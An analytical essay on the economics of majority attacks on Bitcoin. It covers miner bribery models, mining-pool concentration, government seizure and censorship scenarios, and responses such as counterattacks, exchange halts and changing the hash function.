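In Newman's fuller model, which does not depend on guessing what miners expect, miners choose at every block whether to join the attack. A miner who finds a block for the attacker receives an ordinary block reward, to replace the one they gave up, plus a bonus that depends on how close the race is. When a single block could decide the attack, the bonus equals what the largest miner the attacker hopes to recruit would lose. Smaller miners would lose less, so they accept too. Newman shows, by working backwards from the last block, that joining is the best choice at every step for every miner below the size limit. Most of the time the race is not close, so the bonuses are small.

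For Bitcoin, he assumes that miners with at most 5% of the hash rate each hold 60% of it together, and that the other 40% always defend the public chain. The attacker wants to erase 150 blocks, about a day. On these figures:

- The attack takes 750 block intervals on average, a little over five days, and almost certainly succeeds within 2,500, or about 17 days.
- Of the 1,942 block rewards in the expected cost, about 450 replace lost income and the rest are bonuses.
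- The worst case is about 376,000 block rewards, or $53 billion now.
- If miners with at most 3% each hold 80% of the hash rate, the expected cost falls to about 207 rewards, or $29 million, and the worst case to about $18 billion.

Some of these assumptions may make the attack look more expensive than it is. Newman values miners' future at about three years of block rewards, which would be $22 billion today, while Budish's formula values the machines at $7 billion. Using the lower value would reduce the expected cost from $270 million to about $130 million. Newman also assumes that the coins on the attacker's branch are worthless.

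The assumption about ownership is hard to check because miners don't publish who owns what. The combined 370 EH/s of the ten largest listed mining companies equals about 36% of the present network, or 3.6% each on average. So it is plausible that owners with less than 5% of the network each hold most of the machines.

The weakest part of the scheme is the promise to pay. Miners accept small bonuses early on because they believe the attacker would pay enormous ones if the race became close. An anonymous attacker can't make a $53 billion promise believable, and a contract that pays automatically would have to hold the money in advance. It is also hard to imagine who would sell the insurance Newman suggests. A government could make a more believable promise, though miners would struggle to sue it if it didn't pay.

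### What could stop a briber

Newman considers a pact in which miners defend the chain until a certain number of others have joined the attack. He doubts that miners could commit to such a pact, and thinks the attacker could redesign the payments around it. A few large owners might do better without a formal pact. In one of his examples, miners with shares of up to 20% are open to bribes, and two miners with 15% each could stop the attack by acting together. If the ten listed companies always defended the chain, an attacker would have to recruit more than three quarters of everyone else.

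Reputation probably matters to those companies, which have shareholders and lenders. It matters less to small miners, who can collect rewards at new addresses and so take a bribe without anyone knowing. Newman also points out that miners did not leave F2Pool in large numbers after the pool manipulated its block timestamps to earn more, which researchers documented on Ethereum. This suggests that miners tolerate some bad behaviour when the pay is good, although the offence was much smaller than a majority attack.

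Coin Center, a cryptocurrency research and advocacy group, argues that a large double spend would probably crash Bitcoin's price and leave the attacker with little. That wouldn't deter an attacker who had already cashed out or bet on the crash. Early detection is a better defense. A briber would have to make an offer to hundreds of miners, at least one of whom would surely tell the press, and Newman's attack would then run for days in public view. Exchanges could stop accepting deposits long before it ended.

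*A model for Bitcoin's security* emphasises miners' long-term stake, which also gives them a reason to refuse bribes. But that stake protects the network only if the people who have it decide together. Bitcoin holders have far more to lose than miners do. They own roughly $900 billion of bitcoin and could outbid any briber, but each would prefer that someone else paid.

### Who chooses the block in a pool

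Many miners already let a pool's operator choose the contents of the next block and the earlier block it builds on, without being bribed to do so. The operator sends both to the members' machines as a job, or block template, and the machines only search for a winning guess.

If the operator misuses this power, members may not notice from their income. Several of the largest pools, including AntPool and SpiderPool, pay a fixed amount for each near miss, whether or not the pool finds a block. A member of such a pool would be paid as usual while its machines worked on a secret branch.

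The operator's own stake can be small. In Newman's example, an operator who keeps 1% of the pool's profits behaves like a miner a hundredth of the pool's size. At present prices, a pool with 30% of the hash rate handles about $2.2 billion of rewards a year, so a 1% fee would bring in $22 million. If that income is as risky as mining and so requires a 50% yearly return, the business is worth about $44 million, while the members' machines are worth $2.1 billion. Some operators have much more to lose. Bitmain, which owns AntPool, makes most of the world's mining machines, and MARA Pool is private.

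### The GHash.io episode

GHash.io, the only pool to have held a majority of Bitcoin's mining power, belonged to the exchange CEX.io, which also sold customers shares in mining hardware that the pool ran. These customers owned part of a machine but could not switch it to a different pool.

In June 2014 (some later accounts say July), the mining pool GHash.io's share of the hash rate passed 51% for about a day. Bitcoin's price fell about 5%, from $633 to $600, and the developer Peter Todd sold half of his coins. No attack followed. In July the pool promised to stay below 40% and asked other pools to do the same. It also proposed a committee of pools, bitcoin companies and experts to watch for the problem.

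The promise was voluntary, and no one could have enforced it. Even a pool with 40% of the hash rate has about a 50% chance of overtaking six blocks (b10c, 2025, *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*). GHash.io never regained its position, and it stopped mining around the end of 2015, after bitcoin's price had fallen. Its owner also ran an exchange and so needed people to trust bitcoin, which may have been a better safeguard than the promise.

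### The largest pools today

The table shows Hashrate Index figures for two weeks in 2026. A pool's share in a single week can be off by one or two percentage points through luck alone.

| Pool | Mid-May 2026 | Early October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundry USA | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 10.7% | 7.0% |

No single pool has a majority of Bitcoin's mining power, but the two largest together come close, and they reached 51.6% in March, according to *Two Players Quietly Took Over Bitcoin's Mining Power* (Gill, 2026). The three largest had 64% in October.

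Large pools can reorganise the chain without meaning to. In March 2026 Foundry found seven blocks in a row and displaced two that AntPool and ViaBTC had found (*two block reorg at height 941880*, 2026). A pool with 30% of the hash rate should find seven in a row by chance about eight times a year, so the run is not evidence of an attack.

### Do smaller pools use AntPool's templates?

Fewer people may be making the decisions than the names on the blocks suggest. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools*, the pseudonymous developer b10c (2024) compared the jobs that pools sent to their miners and found that several smaller pools sent nearly the same templates as AntPool. The developer suspected that these pools were passing on AntPool's work under their own names.

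More evidence came in March 2025, when AntPool and four smaller pools sent out jobs with the same fault. The jobs tried to create more new coins than the rules allow, and they also built on a block that the rest of the network had never seen. One observer wondered whether this was a botched attempt to mine in secret, but b10c concluded in *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* that AntPool's software probably had a bug.

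b10c estimated that the group, counted as one pool, had about 40% of the hash rate in early 2024. By the same estimate, the group and Foundry together controlled 60% to 70% over the two years to April 2025. Six template producers made more than 95% of blocks.

Newer evidence complicates this. Kumar (2026), in *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?*, studied 124,395 blocks mined between June 2024 and November 2026 to find when each pool started accepting new kinds of transactions. All eight of the larger pools in the group lowered their minimum fee within 11 days of AntPool. But AntPool also adopted four new rules in June 2025, and seven of the eight never did. Even excluding Luxor, whose membership in the group is the least certain, the rest would have been expected to mine 1,835 blocks with one of these new transaction types if they had behaved like other pools, but they mined none.

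If these pools had copied AntPool's current templates, the new transactions would have appeared in their blocks too. Kumar thinks they use older software, either shared or common to the group. The eighth pool, Braiins, adopted all four rules within two days in the summer of 2026, which looks like a single software upgrade. In August, b10c also saw that the group did not all build on the same block during a brief split (*SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, 2026).

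So the group seems to be less unified than it looked in 2024, at least technically. We can't tell from the blocks who would make the decision in an attack. AntPool and the eight pools found 31% of all blocks in Kumar's period. If the group did act as one, it and Foundry would have had about 58% of the hash rate in October, close to the share at which an attack is cheapest in Budish's base case.

### How quickly could miners leave?

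Owners can switch pools by changing little more than a setting on their machines. A pool with 55% of the mining power would lose its majority if one in eleven of its machines moved to other pools. Foundry and the AntPool group, which together have 58%, would lose theirs if about one in seven did.

Miners would have to notice the attack first. The faulty jobs of March 2025 suggest that someone would, because outsiders already monitor the jobs that pools send out, and each job specifies the block it builds on. A job that built on an unknown block would stand out within minutes. However, an operator could send such jobs to only some members, and an attacker who waited for the money before starting would give no advance warning.

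Even owners who notice an attack might not leave the pool. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reports that many miners in the AntPool group rarely or never switch pools, although they could. The base-case attack takes nearly six hours with 59% of the hash rate, and part of that time would be night for many owners. Large companies that watch their machines around the clock could react in time, so the outcome would depend mostly on them.

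### Letting miners build their own blocks

Newer systems let each miner choose the contents of a block and still share rewards through a pool. The pool OCEAN offers one called DATUM. Another, the job declaration part of the Stratum V2 protocol, produced its first block on the main Bitcoin network in June 2026. Kumar found that these systems were still too small to measure separately. OCEAN found about 1% to 3% of blocks in 2026, depending on the week and the source, and not all of its members choose their own block contents.

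If these systems spread, a pool operator could no longer turn members' machines against the network, and the miners who would bear the losses from an attack would again decide whether to take part. But many of them would be small miners, who are the cheapest for Newman's attacker to bribe. He says Stratum V2 also lets miners work on a block that someone else specifies, which would make an attack easier to coordinate.

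Miners can also lose control of their machines without agreeing to it. In November 2026 Braiins reported thefts of hash rate, in which the owners keep their machines but the work goes to someone else. A thief who only wants mining income has the usual reasons not to attack Bitcoin. A thief who wanted to attack would have no machines to lose, and the owners' stake in bitcoin's price would not prevent the attack, because the owners don't control how the stolen hash rate is used.

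## What if the attacker is a government, or acts under its orders?

Unlike someone who steals hash rate, a government doesn't have to hide what it is doing from the machines' owners. It can order them to cooperate and send the police if they refuse. It may also have no interest in making money from Bitcoin. Large enough losses would deter any attacker who wants a profit, provided the attacker bore them, but a government that wants Bitcoin to collapse would regard a fall in price as a success.

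### The Goldfinger attack

Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), who named this attack after the film villain, considered a government or other institution, a protest movement, and an investor with a short position as possible attackers. They doubted that protesters could raise the money, and nobody at the time could place a large enough bet against bitcoin. That left governments, which might attack as "a law enforcement tactic". Their main example was Silk Road, an online drug market that sold more than $8 million of goods a month for bitcoin.

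An attack would have been cheap at the time, because miners earned only 3,600 new bitcoin a day at about $115 each, or roughly $150 million a year. No government tried one. In October 2013 US agents arrested Silk Road's operator and closed the site but left Bitcoin running. A government that objects to one use of bitcoin usually has cheaper tools than a majority attack, so B should include only what an attack would achieve beyond those tools.

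Kroll and colleagues model the attack as a game between Auric and Bond. Auric gains B if Bitcoin collapses. Bond represents everyone who uses bitcoin, and the currency is worth W to him. Bond moves first and sets R, the reward for miners, who compete until they spend all of it on mining. If B is greater than R, Auric then spends slightly more than R to overpower them. Bond keeps W − R if Bitcoin survives and gets nothing if it doesn't.

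If B is larger than W, Bond lets Auric destroy the currency, because protecting it would cost more than it is worth. Otherwise he sets R equal to B and Auric does not attack. In effect, Bitcoin's users pay a tax equal to Auric's gain from destroying the currency, and miners spend it on computation that has no other use.

Bond usually won't know B. If he thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum M, he chooses R to maximise the chance of survival, R/M, multiplied by what he keeps, W − R. If M is less than half of W, he pays M and is safe. Otherwise he pays W/2, and Bitcoin survives with probability W/(2M). With W at $900 billion and M at $1.8 trillion, he would pay $450 billion for a 25% chance of survival.

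In practice, nobody can play Bond's part by paying miners more. Bitcoin's rules fix the number of new coins, and each user would rather have others pay higher fees. Miners earn about $7.4 billion a year, less than 1% of the value of all bitcoin, and matching their machines would cost an outsider about $14.6 billion. An attacker whose benefit B is well above $14.6 billion can go ahead, however much users would have paid to prevent the attack.

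The model also implies that Auric can gain by bluffing. If users believe that an attack is coming, they may sell, and the lower price would drive miners away and make a real attack cheaper. Qubic's announcement of a takeover did not do this kind of lasting damage to Monero, but a threat from a government with a large stock of machines would be easier to believe.

### Buying machines, seizing them or giving orders

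A government that buys machines has no double spend or short position and need not fear its own courts. If it destroys Bitcoin, its machines become worthless, so the attack pays if

**B > X + K**

K is the $14.6 billion. X is mainly electricity, because the attack makes the block rewards worthless too. Running enough machines to match the network costs about $17 million a day at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Buildings and grid connections would add billions more. For comparison, the newest type of US aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, and the United States spends close to $1 trillion a year on its military. Only a rich country could easily afford the attack. Iran, for example, has a military budget of around $8 billion a year.

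An attacker who only wants to stop the network may need fewer machines. *BDoS* describes an attack that makes honest mining unprofitable. The attacker finds a block but publishes only its header, the short summary that proves the work. Other miners know a newer block exists but can't check its contents. If one of them keeps working on the old block and succeeds, the attacker releases the hidden block, and that miner may lose the reward. Miners who were barely covering their electricity costs have a reason to switch off, and if enough do, the chain stops.

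The paper estimates that the attack required 21% of Bitcoin's hash rate in March 2020. On present figures, an outsider would need about a million S21 XPs to reach that share, at a cost of $3.9 billion. Thin profits like today's make the attack easier. However, nobody has tried it on Bitcoin, and miners might keep mining at a loss for a while to defeat it.

A government that seizes machines, or commands the companies that own them, doesn't have to buy any. The attack then pays if

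**B > X + compensation to the owners**

It also needs only half of the existing fleet, whereas someone buying new machines has to match the whole fleet. By Budish's formula, half is worth about $3.5 billion, so paying the owners in full would cost a quarter as much as buying new machines. The political damage could matter more than the expense, particularly in a country where many voters own bitcoin.

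In the remaining case, the miner keeps the machines and follows orders. Let F be the penalty for refusing, in money terms. For this miner, avoiding F is a benefit outside the market, so it takes the place of B. Leaving out the flow cost and any punishment by other countries, the miner obeys if

**F > min(1, Δ/μ)K + ΔQ**

If the government threatens to confiscate the machines, F = K. A price fall can never cost the miner more than K on the machines, so only the loss on its coins could make refusing the better choice. In the earlier example, with $5 billion of machines and $1 billion of coins, the miner should obey unless the price would fall by more than 37%. If the government can take the coins too, the miner should always obey, because a price fall can't cost it more than the full value of its machines and coins, which it would lose by refusing.

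A small miner needs even less persuading, because the price of bitcoin will fall whether or not it joins the attack. A company with other business in the country has more to lose by refusing. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that US-listed miners have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, and a government could also threaten the sites used for that work.

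None of these miners is making a mistake, because the usual argument compares attacking with ordinary mining, and a government can make ordinary mining impossible. Their only other choice is to leave, by switching off the machines, selling them or shipping them abroad, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast the government acts.

### Could a government hide the machines?

Wang and colleagues argue that even a government could not assemble the machines for an attack in secret, though they do not claim that their cash-out limits would stop one. They estimate that an attack would take about 1.4 million new machines, or 47% of a year's world production, and 5.2 to 6.7 gigawatts of power. That much power is 65 to 84 times the 80 megawatts at which, they say, US energy regulators require a report. Satellites could also detect the heat, and customs officers could notice the shipments.

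The real footprint would be more than twice as large, because matching the whole network takes 14 gigawatts and about 15 months of world production. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* notes that Meta doesn't plan to open the first two gigawatts of a data centre in Louisiana until 2030. A government that controls its own grid could move faster by cutting off other customers' power, but it couldn't hide a project of this size.

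A government could still hide what its machines are for, because a mine built for an attack looks like any other mine. Wang and colleagues propose that grid operators flag any load above 50 megawatts and check it against a register of mining companies, but the government could register its machines. It could also mine honestly for years, earn back part of the cost and attack later.

Somebody would also have to act on the discovery. Other miners could buy more machines, but the total reward is fixed, so the extra machines would mostly take income from one another. Manufacturers could refuse to sell, but the dominant one, Bitmain, is a Chinese company, so the Chinese government could overrule its refusal or stop it from supplying anyone else. Discovery may also help a government that wants to scare people out of bitcoin.

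Seizure avoids the problem, since the machines are already plugged in and working. Nothing would look unusual until the order arrived.

### How much mining can each government reach?

Philpot's figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Luxor, a mining services company.

| Country | Share of hash rate | Hash rate (EH/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 36.7% | 345 |
| Russia | 17.2% | 162 |
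| China | 12.2% | 115 |
| Paraguay | 4.7% | 44 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.0% | 28 |
| Oman | 2.8% | 26 |
| Canada | 2.6% | 24 |
| Ethiopia | 2.4% | 23 |
| Indonesia | 1.8% | 17 |
| Norway | 1.7% | 16 |

On these figures, no country hosts a majority of Bitcoin's mining power. The United States and Russia together host 54%, but they are unlikely to cooperate.

The American share may be higher than the table shows. In a survey of 49 mining companies with 48% of the hash rate, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) found that 75.4% of the reported activity was in the United States. If activity means hash rate, those companies' American machines alone made up about 36% of the network (75.4% of 48%). The United States would have reached half if only about a quarter of the remaining hash rate had been there too, and some of it surely was.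 But American hash rate fell by 30 EH/s between March and June 2026 as miners switched off old machines or moved into AI.

A government can also give orders to pool operators, who direct machines in many countries. Four pools with Chinese origins, AntPool, F2Pool, ViaBTC and SpiderPool, found about 54% of blocks in early October. Machine owners abroad could leave these pools, though, and probably would if they noticed in time.

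### What happened when China banned mining

A single government could probably have seized a majority of the hash rate at one time. Rauchs (2021), of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, estimated China's share at 75.5% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. The estimates may be too high, because they come from four pools with about 37% of the hash rate, and three of the four were Chinese. But China's true share in 2019 would have had to be about a third lower than the estimate to fall below half.

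A government can make an attack cheaper for someone else without meaning to. In the spring of 2021 the Chinese government banned mining, rather than using the machines to attack Bitcoin, and the hash rate fell by 51% between 10 May and 1 July, according to *Sabotaging Bitcoin*. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, gives a fall of 38% for June alone. A miner outside China with a quarter of the hash rate in May would have had a majority by July without buying anything.

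The network recovered within six months. Its hash rate bottomed out at 57 EH/s on 27 June and was back to 194 EH/s by 21 December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Many owners had shipped their machines abroad. They were used to moving, because Chinese miners had followed cheap hydropower to Sichuan every rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% over a few months.

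Other miners stayed in China and hid. Reported mining there dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, 22% of the network. The Cambridge researchers think that nobody could have built that much capacity in a month, and that many miners had kept running while disguising their location. More than five years after the ban, Philpot still puts China at 115 EH/s. ForkLog reports that analysts linked a small fall early this year to raids on miners in Xinjiang in December 2025.

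This suggests that a government can stop legal mining quickly but has trouble finding every machine. A seizure would be more likely to succeed than a ban if it came without warning and targeted large, registered companies. Such companies are more typical of American mining than of what is left in China.

### Pools that left out payments

So far, governments have influenced miners mainly by affecting which payments they include, without seizing anything. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with, along with some of their bitcoin addresses. OFAC's guidance names miners among the businesses that help prevent sanctions evasion. Bitcoin Magazine's *Forget About The Strategic Bitcoin Reserve For A Moment* points out that it is unclear whether this forbids miners to include a listed person's payment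 in a block.

In May 2021 the US mining company Marathon Digital Holdings (2021) announced that its new pool would leave out payments involving sanctioned addresses. It argued that excluding "nefarious actors" would reassure investors and regulators, and said large funds had hesitated to buy bitcoin over sanctions. *miningpool-observer* (b10c, 2021) introduced a tool that compares each new block with the one an ordinary miner would have built. The tool found no sign that Marathon's pool ever left out a payment involving a sanctioned address, probably because such payments were rare. The pool's first "clean" block contained payments to Hydra, a Russian drug market.

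Marathon stopped filtering on 31 May, after less than four weeks. Marathon said it was upgrading its software, while The Block's *Marathon says its mining pool will stop censoring transactions* (2021) reports that the company was responding to a backlash from bitcoin users.

In *Six OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing*, b10c (2023) examined six payments that pools had passed over in September and October 2023, and concluded that F2Pool had probably filtered four of them. F2Pool's co-founder confirmed the filtering in one post, wrote in another that he would switch the filter off for now, and later deleted both. The pool found about 14% of blocks at the time, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's Anti-Censorship Ethos Surfaces After Mining Pool F2Pool Acknowledges 'Filter'* (2023). F2Pool began in Asia, so the US sanctions list had affected a pool that was not American.

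F2Pool seems to have resumed filtering. In *Fifteen OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing from blocks* (2025), b10c reports that an exchange sent more than a hundred payments involving sanctioned addresses around the end of 2024. Every other pool with more than 5% of the hash rate included at least one, while F2Pool, with about 11%, had included none since June. If each payment had been equally likely to land in any block, the chance of F2Pool missing a hundred of them would be about one in 100,000. Several payments can share a block, so the actual chance is somewhat higher, but nine F2Pool blocks also lacked a sanctioned payment that should have been in them.

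Filtering cost the pool almost nothing. In one block it gained about 34 cents at today's price by replacing a listed payment with a similar one that was slightly larger and paid a fee 756 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) higher. Members don't seem to have minded much. The pool's share was 16.4% in October 2026, higher than when the filter first became public, though pools gain and lose members for many reasons.

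It is not clear whether F2Pool still filters. b10c's *Bitcoin Network Observations* lists no later post on the subject up to April 2026, but this does not show that the filtering stopped. The US sanctions list has since grown. TRM Labs' *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) reports that in August the Treasury added 30 cryptocurrency addresses, some of them on Bitcoin, belonging to people linked to Iran.

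### When does leaving out payments become censorship?

All the payments that F2Pool skipped went into later blocks from other pools. If miners with a share s of the hash rate ignore a payment, it waits about 10/(1 − s) minutes on average instead of ten. The wait is about 12 minutes if s is 14%, 20 minutes if it is 50%, and an hour and 40 minutes if it is 90%. The payment still goes through, however large the group, as long as the group accepts blocks that contain it.

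Bitcoin Magazine points out that filtering becomes a serious problem when miners with a majority of the computing power also refuse to build on blocks that contain the filtered transactions. This is only a small further step for a group that already filters, and a government could order it.

A group without a majority can also do damage, with a tactic that developers call feather forking. Suppose the American miners, with 36.7% of the hash rate, announce that they will try once to replace any block containing a listed payment. They succeed if they find the next two blocks, and the chance of that is 0.367², or 13%. A miner who includes the payment therefore loses about $19,000 on average, for a fee that is usually less than a dollar. Miners who believe the threat should leave the payment out, even if their own country has no such sanctions.

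Carrying out the threat would cost the American miners about $33,000 on average each time, because they would often waste a block. A government could afford to reimburse them, at least if it happened rarely.

### Why censorship costs an obedient miner so little

Sabotage and censorship affect the inequality very differently. A government that wants to destroy Bitcoin needs a large Δ, and the miners who obey it lose most of their machines' value. Censorship doesn't require the price to fall at all, because the government only wants to block certain payments.

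Most holders would notice nothing, because their payments would stand, blocks would arrive on time, and only a few people would own blocked addresses. If the price fell 1% and did not recover, the miner in the example would lose $125 million on machines and $10 million on coins, while refusing would cost it $5 billion. If Marathon was right that sanctions worries keep large funds away, the price might rise.

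The size of B also suggests that a government would order existing miners to act rather than buy its own machines. TRM Labs found that the 30 addresses listed in August had received about $16.8 million in total. Stopping payments on that scale would not justify spending $14.6 billion on machines, but an order to existing miners costs the government very little.

The price reaction could be worse if people value bitcoin mainly because nobody can block their payments. A blacklist of drug dealers might not worry them, but one that grew to include political opponents probably would. There is no direct evidence, because no majority has ever enforced a blacklist on Bitcoin. The Marathon and F2Pool cases show only how people react when a single pool filters payments that go through anyway. Users also have ways to fight back, which could make lasting censorship expensive.

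### What might hold a government back?

Miners can move, as they did in 2021, but moving millions of machines takes months, so it works better against a slow ban than a sudden seizure. Switching off is quicker and would keep the miners' hash rate from the government, but they would no longer be defending the network. If the American miners switched off rather than attack, the honest network would lose more than a third of its hash rate.

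Other governments might defend Bitcoin. Philpot describes how Iran used subsidised electricity to mine bitcoin and get around sanctions, and countries in that position would want listed payments to keep going through. Their help could matter most when the two sides have nearly equal hash rate. If a censor controlled 52% of the present hash rate, adding about 42 EH/s to the other side, for roughly $600 million, would end its majority. The censor could then buy more machines too, and neither side would have an obvious reason to stop.

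Governments may not pay to defend Bitcoin, since each would rather another did and some might be glad to see it damaged. A country's mining can also be a target. Iran's hash rate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after US and Israeli strikes on its military and energy sites in February 2026. The drop was less than 1% of the network's hash rate, but similar damage in a country with more mining would reduce the number of machines an attacker needs.

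Some governments also own bitcoin. When President Trump ordered the creation of a US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve in March 2025, the government held an estimated 200,000 coins, mostly confiscated from criminals. At today's price they are worth about $8.9 billion, so a 30% fall would cost the government $2.7 billion. That loss adds to ΔQ, but it is small for a government that sees Bitcoin as a threat to its security, and the officials who decided on an attack would not bear it. Owning bitcoin would do even less to discourage censorship, because censorship might barely move the price.

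Governments that mine also have machines to lose. According to Philpot, the state owns most of Venezuela's 6 EH/s, even though the country banned mining again in May 2026. Ethiopia's state investment company is seeking direct stakes in new mines, and state support helped mining grow in the United Arab Emirates and Oman. Together, these four countries have about 9% of the network's hash rate, so the state-owned share is smaller than that.

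That share may grow. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) calls state miners the "natural successors" to the listed American companies that are moving into AI, though VanEck invests in bitcoin and would benefit from a hopeful forecast. Like private miners, state miners would have a reason to protect their income, but they would answer to governments, which can decide that something else matters more than the machines.

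## Can users, exchanges or courts punish an attacker afterwards?

A fall in price does little to deter a hostile government, a pool operator who owns no machines or a trader with a large short position. Some of them might still hold back if they expected users, exchanges or courts to take back the stolen money, make the machines useless or send somebody to prison. But these threats deter an attacker only if the people making them can carry them out and would still want to after the attack.

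| Response | Who acts | What the attacker loses | What other people lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterattack | the victim, with rented or hired machines | the double spend and the rewards on the attacking branch | certainty about which payments stand while the fight lasts |
| Refusing the attacker's branch | developers, exchanges, pools and users | the same | payments made on that branch since it appeared |
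| Longer waits and halts | exchanges | the chance to cash out, if it is not too late | access to their money |
| Changing the hash function | developers and users | all the value of the machines they own | all the value of theirs |
| Prosecution | police and courts | money and liberty | little |

### Attacking the attacker

An exchange that loses money to a double spend could rent mining machines and restore the original chain. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) works out when the threat of such a counterattack would prevent the first attack.

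In this game, the attacker reverses a payment worth v. The exchange can restore the payment at a net cost of c, the attacker can reverse it again at the same cost, and so on until one side gives up. Each reorganisation lowers the value of the disputed coins by a fraction γ of their initial value. An exchange that gives up also loses r, because customers leave or other thieves target it, while an anonymous attacker has no reputation to lose.

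Suppose the payment is worth $10 million, each attack costs $3.5 million, and each one takes 10% off the original value.

| Turn | Who decides | Value of the disputed coins | Result of attacking if the other side then gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | attacker | $10m | +$6.5m |
| 2 | exchange | $9m | +$5.5m |
| 6 | exchange | $5m | +$1.5m |
| 7 | attacker | $4m | +$0.5m |
| 8 | exchange | $3m | −$0.5m |
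| 9 | attacker | $2m | −$1.5m |

If the exchange has no reputation at stake, it gives up at turn 8. The attacker can foresee this, so it will fight at turn 7, which makes it pointless for the exchange to fight at turn 6. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the attacker attacks once and the exchange does nothing.

Now suppose that giving up would also cost the exchange $1.5 million in lost business. At turn 8 it would rather fight and lose $0.5 million than give up. The attacker would lose money by continuing at turn 9, so it would stop and the exchange would win. The attacker therefore can't win at turn 7 or any earlier turn, and never starts.

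Moroz and colleagues prove that the exchange always has the last word if

**r > γv**

Each turn reduces the prize by γv, which is $1 million in the example. An exchange that would lose more than γv by giving up is therefore willing to go at least one turn further than the attacker. *ADESS* (2023), which proposes a mining protocol meant to deter double spends, models the fight instead as a race in which both chains grow at the same speed and each side decides after every block whether to pay for another.

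The result depends on the prize shrinking. If it doesn't, there is no final turn from which to reason backward, and the software developer David Vorick concluded in 2019 that counterattacks would not deter anyone. Moroz and colleagues acknowledge that small coins sometimes kept their price after an attack, but argue that the cost of fighting could rise instead, because each side has to borrow more to continue.

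The game also assumes that the exchange can get machines as easily as the attacker. In February 2020 the rental marketplace NiceHash offered only about 0.5% of Bitcoin's hash rate. If a miner owns 59% of all machines, the exchange can't win even if it rents all the others. A counterattack on Bitcoin is therefore realistic only against someone who controls other people's machines through a pool or bribes, because the owners can switch sides.

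An exchange might ask mining pools to reverse a theft. Binance's chief executive considered asking large pools to do this in May 2019, after a hacker stole about $40 million of bitcoin from the exchange, but he dropped the idea. Pools willing to reverse a theft could also reverse a legitimate payment for someone who falsely claimed it was stolen.

Robbing several exchanges also helps an attacker, because each exchange would rather another fought back. Suppose the attacker in the example takes $2 million from each of ten exchanges. An exchange that fights back pays $3.5 million to recover $1.8 million, and the other nine recover their money for free. A saboteur with a short position is even harder to deter, because each round of fighting lowers Bitcoin's price further.

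There is some evidence of real counterattacks. In February 2020, a monitoring system recorded eight reorganisations of Bitcoin Gold that together reversed about $120,000 of payments. They seem to include three series of attacks and counterattacks, one with four reorganisations and two with two each. Nobody knows who was involved. Somebody was apparently able and willing to counterattack, but that possibility did not prevent the first attack. Victims have to prepare specialised software in advance, and few attackers would expect them to have done so.

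### Refusing the attacker's branch

Victims without mining machines can ask everyone else to reject the attacker's blocks. People could install software that refuses a particular block, however much work is built on it. The attacker would lose the double spend and every reward on the refused branch. In Budish's base case, the attacker would lose the rewards from 20 blocks, or $2.8 million, so the attack would no longer be free. But the attacker would still have the machines and could start again the next day.

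Buterin (2016) argues in *Proof of Stake Design Philosophy* that this kind of agreement protects old payments well. Someone who rewrote the past month would have to persuade the world that the new version was the original, despite the records of newspapers, web archives and every site that tracks the blockchain. He compares this to persuading people that the moon landing never happened. He doesn't think agreement is enough for recent payments, because it is slow and lets disputes drag on. Most double spends would reverse only a few hours of history, and a newcomer who compares two such branches can't easily tell which one people saw first.

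Somebody also has to propose which block to refuse, and the rest have to follow quickly. Developers and pool operators coordinated in a similar way during the chain split of March 2013, but nobody was trying to profit from it.

Exchanges can act faster, because each one decides for itself. On 18 May 2018, two days after the attack on Bitcoin Gold began, its developers advised exchanges to require more confirmations. After attackers reversed about 15 Bitcoin Gold blocks in January 2020, Binance raised the number of confirmations it required for withdrawals from 12 to 20. An exchange that stops withdrawals in time saves all of V. Suspending futures trading or refusing to pay out also reduces φ, the share of a short seller's gain that the attacker collects. Both measures block honest customers too, and a halt does not defend against an attacker who wants to stop people using bitcoin.

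These responses are in tension with Nakamoto's aim of letting people pay each other without a financial institution in between. If a few exchanges and developers decide which transaction history counts, users depend on their judgement and honesty. Many already do. Budish cites Makarov and Schoar's finding that exchanges and similar businesses had been involved in about 75% of Bitcoin's transaction volume since 2015. Relying on an exchange to stop an attack adds little to what those users already entrust to it, but people who use Bitcoin to avoid such companies lose more.

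### Changing the hash function

Users could also replace SHA-256 with a different hash function, which would stop every existing ASIC from mining Bitcoin. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call this the "nuclear option". They describe the threat of it as a newer explanation of why nobody attacks Bitcoin. They say this explanation became more popular because ASICs had replaced ordinary computers for mining and there was little evidence that double spends make a coin's price collapse.

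This response makes the machines worthless even if the price hardly moves, so K replaces min(1, Δ/μ)K in the deterrence inequality. By Budish's formula, an inside attacker with half of the machines would lose about $3.5 billion, compared with $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion from a lasting price fall of 12% to 15%.

The owners of the other half, who had done nothing wrong, would also lose $3.5 billion. If the attacker had brought in new machines, honest miners would lose the whole $7 billion. Either way, honest miners would have good reason to oppose the change, and an attacker might expect users to hesitate. But miners can't veto the change, because users and exchanges decide which coin they treat as bitcoin.

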